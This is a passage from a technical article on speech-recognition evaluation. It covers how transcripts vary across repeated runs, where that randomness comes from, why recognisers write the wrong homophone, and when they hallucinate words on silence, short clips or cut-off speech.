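This measure is one minus the consistency rate that López and colleagues used for their multiple-choice answers. Because it uses no reference transcript, an operator can compute it on live recordings, but it can't detect an error that recurs on every attempt.

Worst of K does use the reference, and takes the highest WER among the K attempts at an utterance:

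$$W_i = \max_{k=1,\ldots,K} \mathrm{WER}(t_{ik}, r_i)$$

A stricter version counts the share of utterances that the recogniser transcribes correctly every time, as in the 40% figure above.

Suppose a recogniser transcribes "take two tablets at seven" correctly four times out of five and once as "take ten tablets at seven". The mean WER is only 4%, but four of the ten possible pairs of transcripts differ, so the pairwise disagreement is 40%. The worst WER is 20%. The error changes the dose, which none of these metrics takes into account.

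As with WER, the tester has to normalise the transcripts before computing these measures. Worst of K can only rise as K grows, so a figure for five attempts isn't comparable with one for 30.

### The same audio sent twice

The resend test sends identical audio twice, back to back, so noise can't explain a change in the transcript. In *MU-Bench*, Li and Ray (2026) ran this test on commercial services with 4,270 utterances in five languages from phone calls to an automated banking agent. They also tested two small changes that leave the speech intact: adding a second of digital silence at the start, and sending the audio as a live stream instead of a complete file. The table gives the percentage of transcripts that changed.

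| Service | Same audio resent | One second of silence added | Streamed instead of sent as a file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0–0.3 | 18.4 | 35 |
| Microsoft Azure | 0–0.3 | 29.4 | 70 |
| Deepgram | 0–0.3 | 20.6 | not tested |
| ElevenLabs | 20 | 28.5 | not tested |
| OpenAI | 45 | 36.6 | 47 |

Three services were practically deterministic, while OpenAI's returned a different transcript for nearly half of the identical requests. Yet the benchmark's score, the share of utterances in which a language model finds a significant error, changed by at most 0.4 percentage points for any service.

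Li and Ray conclude that their leaderboard is stable, which is right for ranking services but doesn't show that the changes were harmless. Many of them probably were, particularly if the count includes punctuation and spelling. But 45% of 4,270 is about 1,900 transcripts, and if 150 of those went from right to wrong while another 150 went from wrong to right, the score would stay the same. The share of utterances that switched between right and wrong across the two submissions would show whether this happened, but Li and Ray report only the net change.

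The resend test reveals little about stability in general. Google's service almost always gave the same transcript for identical audio, but adding one second of silence changed 18.4% of its transcripts. Even deterministic software can give a different output when its input changes slightly. A live microphone never records a sentence exactly the same way twice, so users of a deterministic service may still get varying transcripts. For OpenAI, the silence test is hard to interpret because fewer transcripts changed than when identical audio was resent.

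For OpenAI, streaming the audio changed 47% of the transcripts, about as many as simply resending it, but it also lowered the error score from 27.2% to 24.1%. Random changes in both directions would mostly cancel, so a shift of this size points to a systematic difference between the two ways of sending audio. The share of transcripts changed can't distinguish random changes from systematic ones, so it is best read together with the error score.

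### Five runs of the same old cassettes

The mu-bench utterances last 4.3 seconds on average. Long, poor recordings leave more room for errors, and identical runs on them can produce very different transcripts. The main experiment in *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (Cochran, Dodson and Nore, 2026) tested whether names and local vocabulary in the prompt would improve transcripts of interviews recorded on cassette in Alaska in the 1970s and 1980s. Afterwards, the researchers chose four cassette sides ranging from easy to very hard and transcribed each five times under each of three prompts, using OpenAI's gpt-4o-transcribe and Google's gemini-2.5-flash. The table shows the lowest and highest WER of the five runs without a prompt, with the median in brackets.

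| Cassette side | gpt-4o-transcribe | gemini-2.5-flash |
|---|---|---|
| S18 | 15.7–28.0% (18.1%) | 26.8–36.0% (29.3%) |
| S06 | 36.7–40.9% (37.8%) | 39.1–222.9% (41.3%) |
| S11 | 82.3–82.6% (82.4%) | 82.8–84.1% (83.0%) |
| S03 | 105.0–109.3% (107.1%) | 144.2–524.6% (285.0%) |

Cochran and colleagues describe draws "from 39% to 525% WER on the same audio", but this range combines Gemini's results for S06 and S03. The range for either side alone is still very wide. In the main experiment a week earlier, Gemini had a WER of 283% on S06. Someone who saw only that result would think the recording could not be transcribed, although most runs give a WER near 41%.

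S11 shows why stability and accuracy need separate measures. Both models had almost the same WER on it in every run, above 80%. Two quite different models are unlikely to agree so closely by chance, so the cause is probably the recording or its reference transcript, and running the models again would not fix either.

In the main experiment, giving gpt-4o-transcribe the full context changed the WER by a median of 0.6 points across 19 cassette sides. The reruns showed that this effect is too small to detect with one transcription per condition. The difference between a run with context and a run without it ranged from 10.2 points better to 25.0 points worse, and the middle half of the differences fell between 1.9 points better and 2.7 worse. The same problem affects any comparison of recognisers or settings that relies on a single run over a few long recordings.

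The reruns show that the transcript of a half-hour recording can be usable in one run and worthless in the next. They don't show how common such swings are, because Cochran and colleagues chose the four sides after seeing how the models had performed on them, and Gemini had already failed badly on two of them.

### The same audio under reworded instructions

CTC and transducer systems generally receive only audio. Systems built on general-purpose language models also need a written instruction, and its wording can affect the transcript. Tay and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro in ten different wordings to transcribe the speech and return nothing else. Some were polite requests, some were terse orders, and one told the model that it was a speech recognition engine. They computed the error rate for each wording on accented, children's and older people's speech.

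In English, the wording of the instruction hardly mattered. The standard deviation of the error rate across the ten versions was at most 0.6 points. In Chinese, it was 8.3 points for older speakers, 13.7 for regional accents and 46.1 for children. For comparison, the model's error rate on Chinese children's speech was 58.6% with the benchmark's default instruction.

Such a large spread could arise in two ways. The wording may change how the model handles many of the clips, for instance whether it transcribes unclear speech or apologises for not understanding it. Or a few very long transcripts may dominate the average. Each Chinese set has 1,000 short clips, and the model could write up to 2,048 tokens for each. If the clips contain about ten characters each, five erroneous transcripts of 2,000 characters would add 100 points to the character error rate. An operator would need a better instruction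 in the first case and a limit on output length in the second, and the utterance-level measures described above would show which case applies.

Random sampling may also contribute to the spread. Tay and colleagues let the model choose its words with a small amount of randomness and report one error rate per wording, without repeats, so part of the spread might have appeared if they had sent the same instruction ten times. The cassette experiment avoids this problem by repeating each prompt five times. On recording S06, Gemini's WER ranged from 39% to 223% without a prompt, from 38% to 342% with general instructions, and from 46% to 72% with full context. These ranges overlap too much for five runs to establish which prompt is best for that recording, although the extreme results did not occur with full context.

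### Where the randomness comes from

Some systems vary by design. At each step, the decoder assigns a score zᵢ to every possible token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

T is the temperature. As T approaches zero, the most likely token gets all the probability, so the decoder always picks it (greedy decoding). At a higher temperature, the decoder draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, so a token with a probability of 10% comes up about one time in ten.

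Greedy decoding should give the same transcript every time, but on shared servers it sometimes doesn't. Computers round after every operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 is lost in rounding, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. A graphics processor adds up millions of numbers in an order that can depend on the other requests in the same batch, so those requests can slightly change an utterance's scores.

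In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how much token probabilities vary when language models answer the same written questions repeatedly. They ran the same prompts 50 times, in batches with varying other prompts, on four kinds of processor. The probabilities varied noticeably when they were between about 0.1 and 0.9, and hardly at all near 0 or 1. Larger batches increased the variation, while the model and the processor made little difference.

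The softmax function explains the pattern. With only two candidate tokens, the probability p of the first depends on the difference between their scores, and a small change in that difference changes p by about p(1 − p) times as much. Changing the difference by 0.1 moves a probability of 0.5 by about 2.5 percentage points, but a probability of 0.99 by only about 0.1 percentage points. Under greedy decoding, the rounding changes the chosen token only if it reverses the order of the top two candidates, so they must be almost tied. Such ties should be rare in clear speech and more common with unclear speech or similar-sounding words.

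In an encoder-decoder or a system built on a language model, one changed token can alter the rest of the transcript, whereas with CTC the change usually stays local. Longer transcripts are also more likely to change. If rounding changed one token in 10,000, a 12-word command would come out differently in about one of every 800 runs, but a 5,000-word interview would differ in about 39% of runs.

*Beyond BLEU* (2026) allows a rough comparison of the two causes. It describes a system for evaluating sign-language translation in which some stages decode greedily and one partly samples at a temperature of 0.7. Between two runs, the greedy stages returned identical text in 98% to 99.96% of calls, and the partly sampled stage in only 58% to 63%. By comparison, the 20% and 45% of transcripts that changed on resending in mu-bench look more like the effect of sampling than of rounding, since the utterances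 were short. This is only a guess by analogy, because Li and Ray left the services at their default settings and did not investigate the cause.

Hosted services can also change from week to week because providers update models without renaming them. Cochran and colleagues note that neither of the two services they tested offered a fixed version. Sending the audio twice in immediate succession, as Li and Ray did, largely rules out a model update between the two runs. Someone who runs an open model on their own machine can remove most of the randomness by decoding greedily, processing one recording at a time and keeping the hardware and software fixed, but the recogniser would still be sensitive to small changes in the sound.

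### One disturbance on top of another

A real recording has often passed through several disturbances in a row. When a caller speaks into a mobile phone in a noisy kitchen, the phone compresses the sound, the network may convert it to another format, and the company receiving the call may compress it again for storage. The robustness benchmarks described above don't measure how errors grow along such a chain. The first version of Speech Robust Bench applies its disturbances one at a time, and Tay and colleagues passed each recording through a single telephone codec once. The mu-bench calls travelled over real phone lines from callers' own surroundings, but there are no undamaged copies to compare them with.

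The effect of a second pass should depend on the disturbance. The landline codec G.711 rounds each sample to one of 256 levels. If the volume stays the same, a second pass changes almost nothing because every sample is already at one of those levels. The GSM mobile codec describes speech with a small set of estimated parameters, so a second pass approximates an approximation and the errors can build up. Adding a second, independent noise of equal power lowers the SNR by 3 dB. The order can also matter, since noise affects which peaks the hardware cuts off only if it is added before clipping.

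To measure compounding properly, a tester would transcribe the clean audio, the audio with disturbance A, the audio with disturbance B, and the audio with both. If Δ is the rise in WER over the clean audio, the interaction is

$$I = \Delta_{AB} - \Delta_A - \Delta_B$$

A positive I means that the two perturbations do more harm together than their separate effects suggest. The results of Lebryk and colleagues for white noise alone and those of Saini and colleagues for noisy rooms hint at such an effect, but the studies differ in too many other ways to estimate I from them. Repeated encoding needs to be tested in the same way, with a transcript after every pass.

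### The worst of many attempts

Even a small chance of failure becomes important if there are enough attempts. If each attempt fails with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one failure in K attempts is

$$P(\text{at least one failure}) = 1 - (1-p)^K$$

If attempts are independent, a command that fails 2% of the time has an 18% chance of failing at least once in 10 attempts and a 64% chance in 50. Someone who uses the command once a day will probably see it fail within two months, although a test with one attempt per command would show a 98% success rate.

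The formula also shows that a small test can easily miss the problem. If a failure occurs 2% of the time, five repetitions, as in the cassette experiment, have only a 10% chance of revealing it, and thirty, as in the WERV test, have a 45% chance. A tester needs 149 repetitions for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

If the four sides are treated as interchangeable, the cassette results clearly violate the independence assumption. With gpt-4o-transcribe, 14 of the 60 runs (23%) had a WER above 100%. At that rate, each side would have a 98% chance of at least one such failure in 15 independent runs. But all 14 failures came from the 15 runs of side S03.

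An average failure rate of 2% doesn't determine how many utterances will fail at least once over repeated attempts. If attempts are independent and every utterance fails 2% of the time, about 18% of utterances will fail at least once in 10 attempts. If 2% of utterances always fail and the rest never do, only 2% will fail at least once, however many attempts there are. Repeating or voting can help in the first case but not in the second. Without assuming independence, the probability of at least one failure in 10 attempts at 2% each can be anywhere from 2% to 20%, so 18% is close to the worst case.

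In everyday use, repeated attempts often fail for the same reason. For example, an extractor fan may still be running when the user repeats a command, and the user's accent and microphone haven't changed. Resending the same file to a deterministic recogniser only produces the same transcript, so it isn't a new attempt. People also change how they speak after a failure, often by talking more slowly or loudly, which may make recognition better or worse. To get a realistic figure, testers therefore have to repeat the attempts under the conditions that users will face, and keep the results for each utterance and speaker separate.

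## Why do recognisers write the wrong homophone?

If a user says "call Sara" and the assistant writes "call Sarah", repeating the name more clearly won't help, even in a silent room, because both spellings have the same pronunciation. Such errors follow from the way a recogniser combines the sound with its estimate of how likely each wording is. The formula for combining them also shows which sound-alike errors a better microphone would fix.

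### Identical sounds leave the choice to the prior

With separate acoustic and language models, each candidate's score is P(X|W)P(W). Dividing one candidate's score by another's gives the odds between them:

$$\frac{P(W_1 \mid X)}{P(W_2 \mid X)} = \frac{P(X \mid W_1)}{P(X \mid W_2)} \times \frac{P(W_1)}{P(W_2)}$$

The first fraction on the right compares how well the two candidates fit the recording. If they sound identical, every recording fits them equally well and the fraction is 1. Only the ratio of the priors remains, so the sound of the word itself does not affect the choice.

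If nine in ten users who ask for this name want a Sarah, and the rest of the request gives no further clue, a recogniser that always writes the more likely spelling is wrong 10% of the time. Removing all the noise doesn't change the odds, so the error rate stays at 10%. A recogniser that chose the spelling at random according to its probability would do worse, with an error rate of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%.

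The 10% error rate falls entirely on users who want "Sara", who get the wrong spelling every time. The recogniser's pairwise disagreement is still zero, because it always writes "Sarah".

Other words in the sentence can shift the odds, because P(W) applies to the whole transcript. After "nice to", the prior might favour "meet" over "meat" by a thousand to one, and the recogniser would be wrong about once in a thousand such cases. For a given context c, the lowest error rate that any recogniser can reach on a set of exact homophones is

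$$1 - \max_i P(w_i \mid c)$$

Real systems do worse than this, because their priors come from training text that may not match what users say.

Recognisers that learn P(W|X) in a single network have the same limit. If two users say names that sound the same but are spelled differently, and no difference between the recordings reveals the spelling, a deterministic network writes the same name for both and gets at least one wrong. Homophone errors can still vary between attempts if two spellings have nearly equal scores in that context.

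### Near-homophones, shifted boundaries and foreign words

Near-homophones sound slightly different, so cleaner audio helps the recogniser tell them apart. In the earlier example, a prior of five to one for "fifty" outweighed the sound of "fifteen". On a clearer recording, the sound might favour "fifteen" by a hundred to one, which would easily outweigh the same prior. In heavy noise this ratio approaches 1, and the recogniser has to treat "fifteen" and "fifty" almost as if they were exact homophones.

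A shifted word boundary can produce either kind of ambiguity. *Processing of non-contrastive subphonemic features in French homophonous utterances* gives the example of "la locution" (the phrase) and "l'allocution" (the speech), which have the same sounds in the same order. Listeners can only partly tell them apart without context. English recognisers also make many word-boundary errors in which the sounds match less closely. Ruiz and Federico (2019), in *Phonetically-Oriented Word Error Alignment for Speech Recognition Error Analysis in Speech Translation*, list "and sending" for "ascending", "soy clones" for "cyclones" and "cents a great" for "centigrade" from one system's transcripts of TED talks.

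In these examples the recogniser replaced a longer word with several shorter ones. Ruiz and Federico suggest that the longer word was sometimes missing from the recogniser's vocabulary, so it could not be output. Current systems build words from smaller pieces and can in principle spell anything, but a rare word still has a low prior, and a string of common words may score higher. The prior can also make the recogniser drop a word that the speaker said. The same system transcribed "crude leaf" as "crudely", which Ruiz and Federico attribute to the language model giving "leaf" a low probability after "crude".

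A recogniser that handles more than one language has to identify the language before choosing between words that sound alike. English "nine" and German "nein" (no), for example, sound practically the same. If the recogniser identifies the language as English, it gives "nein" almost no prior probability, however clearly the speaker says it. This error is particularly likely when speakers switch language in the middle of a sentence, because the surrounding words then support the wrong language.

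### Noise can damage the words that decide

Exact homophones sound the same even in clean audio, but cleaner audio can make the neighbouring words that reveal the spelling easier to recognise. French has many such cases. In "Elle a perdu les livres" (she lost the books), "livres" sounds exactly like the singular "livre". Only the article reveals the plural, and "les" differs from the singular "le" in a single vowel. If noise makes the recogniser mistake "les" for "le", it will probably write "le livre", which is also good French, so a reader who sees only the transcript has no reason to suspect an error. The one damaged vowel then causes two word errors in a five-word sentence, a WER of 40%.

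In *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (2023), Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues examined how recognisers use these cues. They collected 1,000 French recordings in which an article, pronoun or noun phrase determined the spelling of a later word. To measure how much the later word depended on the cue, they set the cue's contribution to zero inside one layer of the network and checked how much the later word's representation changed.

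Mohebbi and colleagues found that in a CTC model, the audio frames for the noun took in a lot of information from the spoken article, mostly in the middle layers. This mixing was much weaker in Whisper's encoder. Whisper's decoder worked out whether the noun was singular or plural mainly from the article it had already written, so it is plausible that when Whisper writes the wrong article, it will also get the noun wrong. But the experiment doesn't measure how often a wrong article leads to a wrong noun, because it added no noise and used only recordings in which all five models had transcribed both words correctly.

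### Do "time" and "thyme" really sound the same?

The argument that only the prior determines which homophone a recogniser writes depends on homophones being acoustically identical, but phonetic research suggests that many differ slightly. In *Time and Thyme Are not Homophones*, Gahl (2008) measured 80,179 instances of 223 homophone pairs in American telephone conversations. The rarer word of each pair lasted 396 milliseconds on average, and the more common word lasted 368.

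Rarer words might last longer for reasons other than their frequency, such as coming just before a pause more often. Gahl predicted the duration of the more common homophone from several such factors, including speaking rate, nearby pauses and how predictable the word was from the next one. These factors explained 43% of the variation between words. Adding the word's frequency raised this to 48%, so frequency seems to have a small effect of its own.

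Most earlier experiments had found no difference, but they were small, with at most 25 pairs. The results also depended on the task. In one experiment that Gahl cites, speakers pronounced "need" and "knead" with different durations in meaningful sentences, but not in a fixed phrase such as "say ... to me again". In another, speakers pronounced "bridal" with a higher pitch than "bridle", apparently because "bridal" has happier associations. *Cut (n) and cut (v) are not homophones* (2017) reports that frequency also affects duration when a noun and a verb share a spelling.

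A difference of 28 milliseconds gives a recogniser very little to work with. Take a pair with exactly this gap, and assume that the duration d of each word varies around its mean with a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds. If the durations follow a normal distribution, the evidence for the rarer word is

$$\ln \frac{P(d \mid \text{rarer})}{P(d \mid \text{commoner})} = \frac{396 - 368}{100^2}\,(d - 382)$$

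A recogniser using only duration would choose correctly about 56% of the time if both words were equally common, compared with 50% for guessing. The word would have to last almost 1.2 seconds for its duration to outweigh a prior of nine to one.

The difference in duration can be much larger when one of the words is a function word, such as an article or pronoun. In Gahl's recordings, "our" averaged 168 milliseconds and "hour" averaged 291. She excluded such pairs from the main comparison because speakers may produce function words by a different mental process, but a recogniser can use the difference whatever its cause.

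### Why French, Mandarin and Japanese are more exposed

English has many homophones, but most differ in grammar or meaning, so a few neighbouring words are usually enough to tell them apart. English speakers also pronounce most written endings, so a recogniser can distinguish "book" from "books" by the sound alone.

French spelling reflects an older pronunciation. Mohebbi and colleagues explain that writers mark number on nouns, adjectives and third-person verbs, but listeners can generally hear it only in articles and pronouns. Almost every sentence therefore contains endings that the recogniser has to infer from another word.

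Sometimes the rest of the sentence doesn't show which homophone the speaker meant. *Evaluation of Automated Speech Recognition Systems for Conversational Speech* (2022) gives the example "On leur a donné leurs livres" (they were given their books), which Apple's Siri transcribed with "leur livre" (their book) at the end. Both versions are correct French and sound the same. In a test of 30 sentences with "leur" or "leurs", Siri got 10 right and a human listener got 25. The comparison is unfair to Siri, since the listener only had to choose between two spellings and would have got about 15 right by guessing. The test is also too small and too old to be much of a guide to current systems.

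Each Mandarin character stands for one syllable. Several thousand characters are in everyday use, but the language has only roughly 1,300 different syllables, or about 400 ignoring tones. Most words have two syllables, which removes much of the ambiguity. But some very common words have only one, such as "he", "she" and "it", which are written with different characters and all pronounced tā. In a short sentence such as "tā has arrived", a recogniser without context from the conversation can only choose the most common character.

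Japanese borrowed thousands of Chinese words but not their tones, so many words that were distinct in Chinese became homophones. For example, "kaiki" can mean a return or a recovery from illness, depending on the characters. Japanese writers can often choose between characters and a phonetic script for the same word. If the reference uses one and the recogniser uses the other, the scorer may count an error even though both are correct.

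### What listeners do with the same few words

People hear the same ambiguous sounds, so their mistakes help show how much of the difficulty comes from the language and how much from the recogniser. The French words "et" (and) and "est" (is) are a good test because they are extremely common and many speakers pronounce them alike. Nemoto, Vasilescu and Adda-Decker (2008), in *Speech Errors on Frequently Observed Homophones in French*, asked people to transcribe short excerpts containing one of these words.

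The recognisers of the time used 4-gram language models, which predict each word from the three before it. Nemoto and colleagues limited the excerpts so that listeners had roughly the same context as such a model. Listeners tended to make errors in the same places as the recogniser, but they made fewer. Since the context was similar, the listeners must have made better use of the words or heard something that the recogniser did not detect.

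The recordings support the second explanation at least partly. Duration, voicing and nearby pauses helped an automatic classifier to separate "et" from "est". Words that a recogniser's pronunciation dictionary lists as identical may therefore be pronounced slightly differently in real speech, as Gahl found for English.

Vasilescu, Adda-Decker and colleagues (2009) extended the test to American English in *A perceptual investigation of speech transcription errors involving frequent near-homophones*. Their excerpts were seven words long with the critical word in the middle, just long enough to contain every four-word sequence that a 4-gram model could use to assess that word. Listeners made significantly more errors on excerpts where the recogniser had got the middle word wrong than on those where it had got it right.

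Vasilescu and colleagues attribute the errors that people and machines share to the ambiguity of the excerpts. That is probably part of the reason, but mumbled speech is also hard for both to recognise, so some of these errors may have had nothing to do with homophones.

Varying the length of the excerpts tests the effect of context more directly. *Cross-lingual study of ASR errors* did this with homophones and near-homophones in French and English, and found that the listeners' word error rate fell significantly as the excerpts became longer. A made-up French example shows why. "Le directeur est le frère du maire" means "the manager is the mayor's brother", but with "et" in place of "est", the same sounds mean "the manager and the mayor's brother". If the next words are "sont arrivés" (have arrived), only "et" makes sense.

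Modern recognisers are no longer limited to 4-grams and can use the whole utterance. But many voice commands contain only three or four words, so this often adds little context.

### Counting errors that share a pronunciation

Ordinary WER can't distinguish homophone errors from other errors because it compares only spellings. To find homophone errors, a scorer has to convert the reference and the output into pronunciations, align them and look for places where the words differ but the sounds match.

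Shifted word boundaries make it hard to align a recogniser's output with the reference transcript. When a recogniser writes "and that to me" for "anatomy", the standard WER alignment pairs "anatomy" with "me" and counts the other three words as insertions. To correct such cases, Ruiz and Federico's phonetically oriented word error rate (POWER) first finds runs of adjacent errors that include at least one substitution. It then uses a speech synthesiser's text analysis to turn the words in each run into phonemes, the basic speech sounds of a language, with markers for word and syllable boundaries. It aligns the phonemes with as few edits as possible, but pairs vowels only with vowels and consonants only with consonants, and never replaces a boundary marker with a sound.

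In the second stage, POWER groups the aligned phonemes back into words. If one word matches several, or several match several, it labels the group a substitution span. The score is

$$\mathrm{POWER} = \frac{S + D + I + SS}{N}$$

S, D, I and N mean the same as in WER, and SS is the total size of the spans, where a span's size is the number of words on its longer side. In the example, the recogniser wrote "loaning human and that to me" for "learning human anatomy". WER counts two substitutions and three insertions, while POWER counts one substitution and a span of size four. Both metrics count five errors, so POWER's advantage is in how it labels them.

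Ruiz and Federico applied both methods to the output of eight English recognisers from a 2013 evaluation on TED talks. The table gives the average share of each type of error.

| Type of error | Standard alignment | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| One word for another | 62.3% | 46.4% |
| Substitution span | – | 30.0% |
| Deletion | 17.9% | 13.8% |
| Insertion | 19.8% | 9.8% |

About half of the apparent insertions belonged to a longer word that the recogniser had split up. Ruiz and Federico use "homophonic" for phrases that only sound similar, such as "and decent size" for "anesthetize", so the 30.0% is not the share of homophone errors. POWER counts exact single-word homophones, such as "too" for "two", as ordinary substitutions and doesn't separate them from other errors.

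POWER also works only for English, because it depends on hand-made pronunciation resources, as *A Text-To-Text Alignment Algorithm for Better Evaluation of Modern Speech Recognition Systems* (2025) points out. In *Match ‘em*, Parsons, Kvale and colleagues align words and characters together, compare characters by how speakers produce the corresponding sounds, and repair words that the recogniser has split or joined.

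### Why a better recogniser can have a higher homophone share

A simpler measure is the share of substitutions in which the wrong word has the same reading as the right one. If H is the number of these homophone errors and O the number of other substitutions, the share is

$$\text{homophone share} = \frac{H}{H + O}$$

Magoshi, Sakai and Kawahara (2026), in *Phoneme-Guided Initialization for LLM-based Speech Recognition*, studied recognisers in which a language model writes the transcript. They first trained the audio encoder to turn speech into phonemes and, separately, the language model to turn phonemes into ordinary text, which requires a lot of text but no recordings. They then connected the two parts and trained the whole system on transcribed speech. For comparison, they built a baseline without the language model's phoneme training.

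The table shows the results for different amounts of transcribed speech. In each cell, the first figure is for the baseline and the second for the system with phoneme training.

| Training speech | Character error rate | Homophone share |
|---|---|---|
| Mandarin, 10 hours | 39.1% → 11.1% | 13.2% → 37.8% |
| Mandarin, 50 hours | 11.2% → 5.7% | 37.4% → 50.1% |
| Mandarin, full set | 6.5% → 4.1% | 49.7% → 54.1% |
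| Japanese, 10 hours | 20.8% → 11.7% | 5.3% → 9.4% |
| Japanese, 36 hours | 13.5% → 9.8% | 7.4% → 10.2% |

Phoneme training lowered the error rate and raised the share of errors that were homophones in every row. In one Japanese example, the baseline replaced "kinji" (approximation) with "ninshiki" (recognition), a plausible word that sounds quite different. The system with phoneme training made errors such as writing "kaiki" with the characters for recovery from illness instead of those for return.

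The share of homophone errors rises because other errors fall faster. If every Mandarin character error is treated as a substitution, multiplying the two figures gives a rough rate of homophone errors. With 10 hours of speech, homophone errors fell from about 5.2 to 4.2 per 100 characters, while other errors fell from about 34 to 7. Magoshi and colleagues didn't test a language model trained on the same text without phonemes, so part of the gain may come from the extra text in the target language.

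A higher share of homophone errors doesn't always mean a better system. In another version, the language model wrote out the phonemes before the characters. Phoneme training raised that version's homophone share on the full Mandarin set from 48.8% to 53.9%, but the character error rate also rose, from 6.4% to 6.9%. By the same rough calculation, homophone errors increased from 3.1 to 3.7 per 100 characters, while other errors hardly changed. The number of homophone errors per 100 characters is therefore more informative than the share alone.

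The results also depend on which pronunciations count as the same. For Mandarin, Magoshi and colleagues compared pinyin, the standard romanisation, without tone marks. By this measure, a recogniser that writes a character pronounced zhī instead of one pronounced zhì has made a homophone error, although the tones are audible and better acoustic modelling could separate them. The Mandarin figures therefore overstate exact homophone errors. For Japanese, the researchers compared whole words in kana, a phonetic script that doesn't record pitch accent, so some of those pairs may also differ audibly.

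Mandarin was scored by character and the other languages by word, so they are hard to compare directly. Still, the share stayed below 3% for Urdu and below 1% for Tatar, whose writing systems follow pronunciation more closely, which fits the idea that spelling creates much of the problem. Magoshi and colleagues conclude that the errors left after phoneme training come mainly from choosing the wrong characters, not from misrecognising sounds. This is plausible for Mandarin, with the reservation about tones. In Japanese, about nine in ten of the substitutions they could score still had a different reading from the reference, so most of those errors must have another cause.

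## When do recognisers write words that nobody said?

A hallucination has no basis in the recording, unlike a homophone error, which starts from sounds the speaker made. Hallucinations happen most often when the audio contains little or no speech. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) lists examples in which Whisper transcribed a rooster as "i'm the best", a jackhammer as "thank you" and a car horn as "the train is coming up".

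### Why the decoder keeps writing

Whisper's decoder can return an empty transcript only by choosing the end marker as its first token. If z is the score that the softmax function turns into a probability, the margin of the end marker is

$$m = z_{\text{end}} - \max_i z_i$$

where the maximum covers all tokens that would add text. Under greedy decoding, the transcript stays empty only if m is positive at the first step. Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026), in *The Null Token Knows*, measured m on clips without speech for which Whisper had invented text. For the large-v3 model it was −4.9 at the first step, so the most likely piece of text was about 134 times as probable as the end marker.

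The scores do reflect the absence of speech. In large-v3, the end marker scored higher on a random clip without speech than on a random clip of speech 99.9% of the time, but even without speech it rarely outscored the text tokens. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, attributes this to training, in which the decoder learned to write fluent text and hardly ever to write nothing. That is plausible, but Borodin and colleagues' measurements don't establish the cause.

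The formula for homophones also applies to whole sentences. When the audio fits all candidates equally, the prior determines the output. The prior is higher for phrases that were common in the training data. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (Atwany, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research linking Whisper's "Thank you for watching" to YouTube videos.

Each token then becomes context for the next, so "thank you" makes "for watching" more likely. The same feedback causes loops. Suppose that after each copy of a phrase, the decoder writes another with probability r. It will write an average of 1/(1 − r) copies, counting the first, or two if r is 0.5 and 50 if r is 0.98. Repetition tends to raise r, because a phrase that has appeared five times is a strong clue to what comes next. Under greedy decoding, the loop may run until the decoder reaches its length limit.

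Zolkepli tested recognisers on 1,440 clips in which a sound unit was repeated a known number of times. On 95% of the clips, large-v3 wrote no more copies than the clip contained. Turbo, a faster version with four decoder layers instead of 32, wrote at least 18 times as many copies as the clip contained on the worst 5%. Even a few of these loops, in which the model keeps writing the same text, can greatly raise the word error rate. One Malay version of turbo had a word error rate of 60.7% on real Malaysian speech, but 33.9% without the roughly 1% of clips on which it looped.

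### Designs that follow the audio frame by frame

A CTC recogniser can label every silent frame as blank, and its output ends when the frames end. This is partly why Peng and colleagues chose CTC for OWSM-CTC in 2024, whereas earlier OWSM models were encoder-decoders.

Borodin and colleagues compared the designs more recently, though they did not include OWSM-CTC. They ran 15 recognisers on 630 clips of silence, noise and instrumental music, and counted every transcript that contained at least one letter. The eight encoder-decoders, including OWSM v3.1 and six sizes of Whisper, wrote something on 74.3% to 99.7% of the clips. The five CTC models did so on 11.1% to 61.4%, and the two transducers on 1.9% and 24.8%. None of the CTC models or transducers wrote anything on the 80 clips of silence and room tone.

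These figures may understate the difference, because the CTC models and transducers usually wrote short fragments, which counted as much as whole sentences. But the models were also trained on different data, so their design may not explain all of the difference.

### Pauses, short commands and cut-off speech

Hallucinations also occur in recordings of people talking. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke and colleagues, 2024), the best-known study, used more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of speech from people with and without the language disorder aphasia. According to Zolkepli's summary, about 1% of Whisper's transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Of these hallucinations, 38% were potentially harmful, for instance because they added violence or implied a false authority. They were more common for speakers who made longer pauses, which fits the WildASR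 finding that noise gaps made recognition of conversation worse.

Very short utterances also trigger hallucinations. Tay and colleagues selected real recordings, such as "stop" or "next", with fewer than six words, or fewer than six characters in the Asian languages. For a second test, they cut off longer recordings in the middle of a sentence or word and shortened the reference to match. They used a language model to judge which transcripts contained hallucinations. The table shows averages across the seven systems in WildASR. Error rates are WER for English and CER for the other languages.

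| Language | Short: error rate | Short: hallucinated | Cut off: error rate | Cut off: hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 51.1% | 29.0% | 16.5% | 8.9% |
| Chinese | 37.2% | 28.1% | 26.3% | 25.0% |
| Japanese | 72.3% | 32.6% | 60.7% | 28.8% |
| Korean | 64.1% | 38.0% | 28.1% | 23.0% |

The figure of 60.7% for cut-off Japanese speech owes much to Qwen2-Audio, which had a CER of 224.4%. Without it the average is 33.5%.

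Tay and colleagues suggest that short clips give the decoder little sound to work with, and that developers often remove such clips from the training data. When speech is cut off, the decoder fills in a likely ending from its prior. In their hypothetical example, a user says "delete", the recogniser writes "delete all", and a voice agent might then delete far too much. Some completions are harmless, since most people who heard "take two tabl" would also write "tablets".

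### Why published rates range from 1% to 100%

In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) tested seven leading recognisers of mid-2025 for hallucinations. They ran the recognisers on 57,390 segments of company earnings calls and picked segments on which the transcripts disagreed most. Annotators listened to 3,611 of these and marked text as hallucinated if it matched no sound. The share of these segments with a hallucination ranged from 21.4% for CrisperWhisper, a modified Whisper, to 43.8% for Whisper large-v2.

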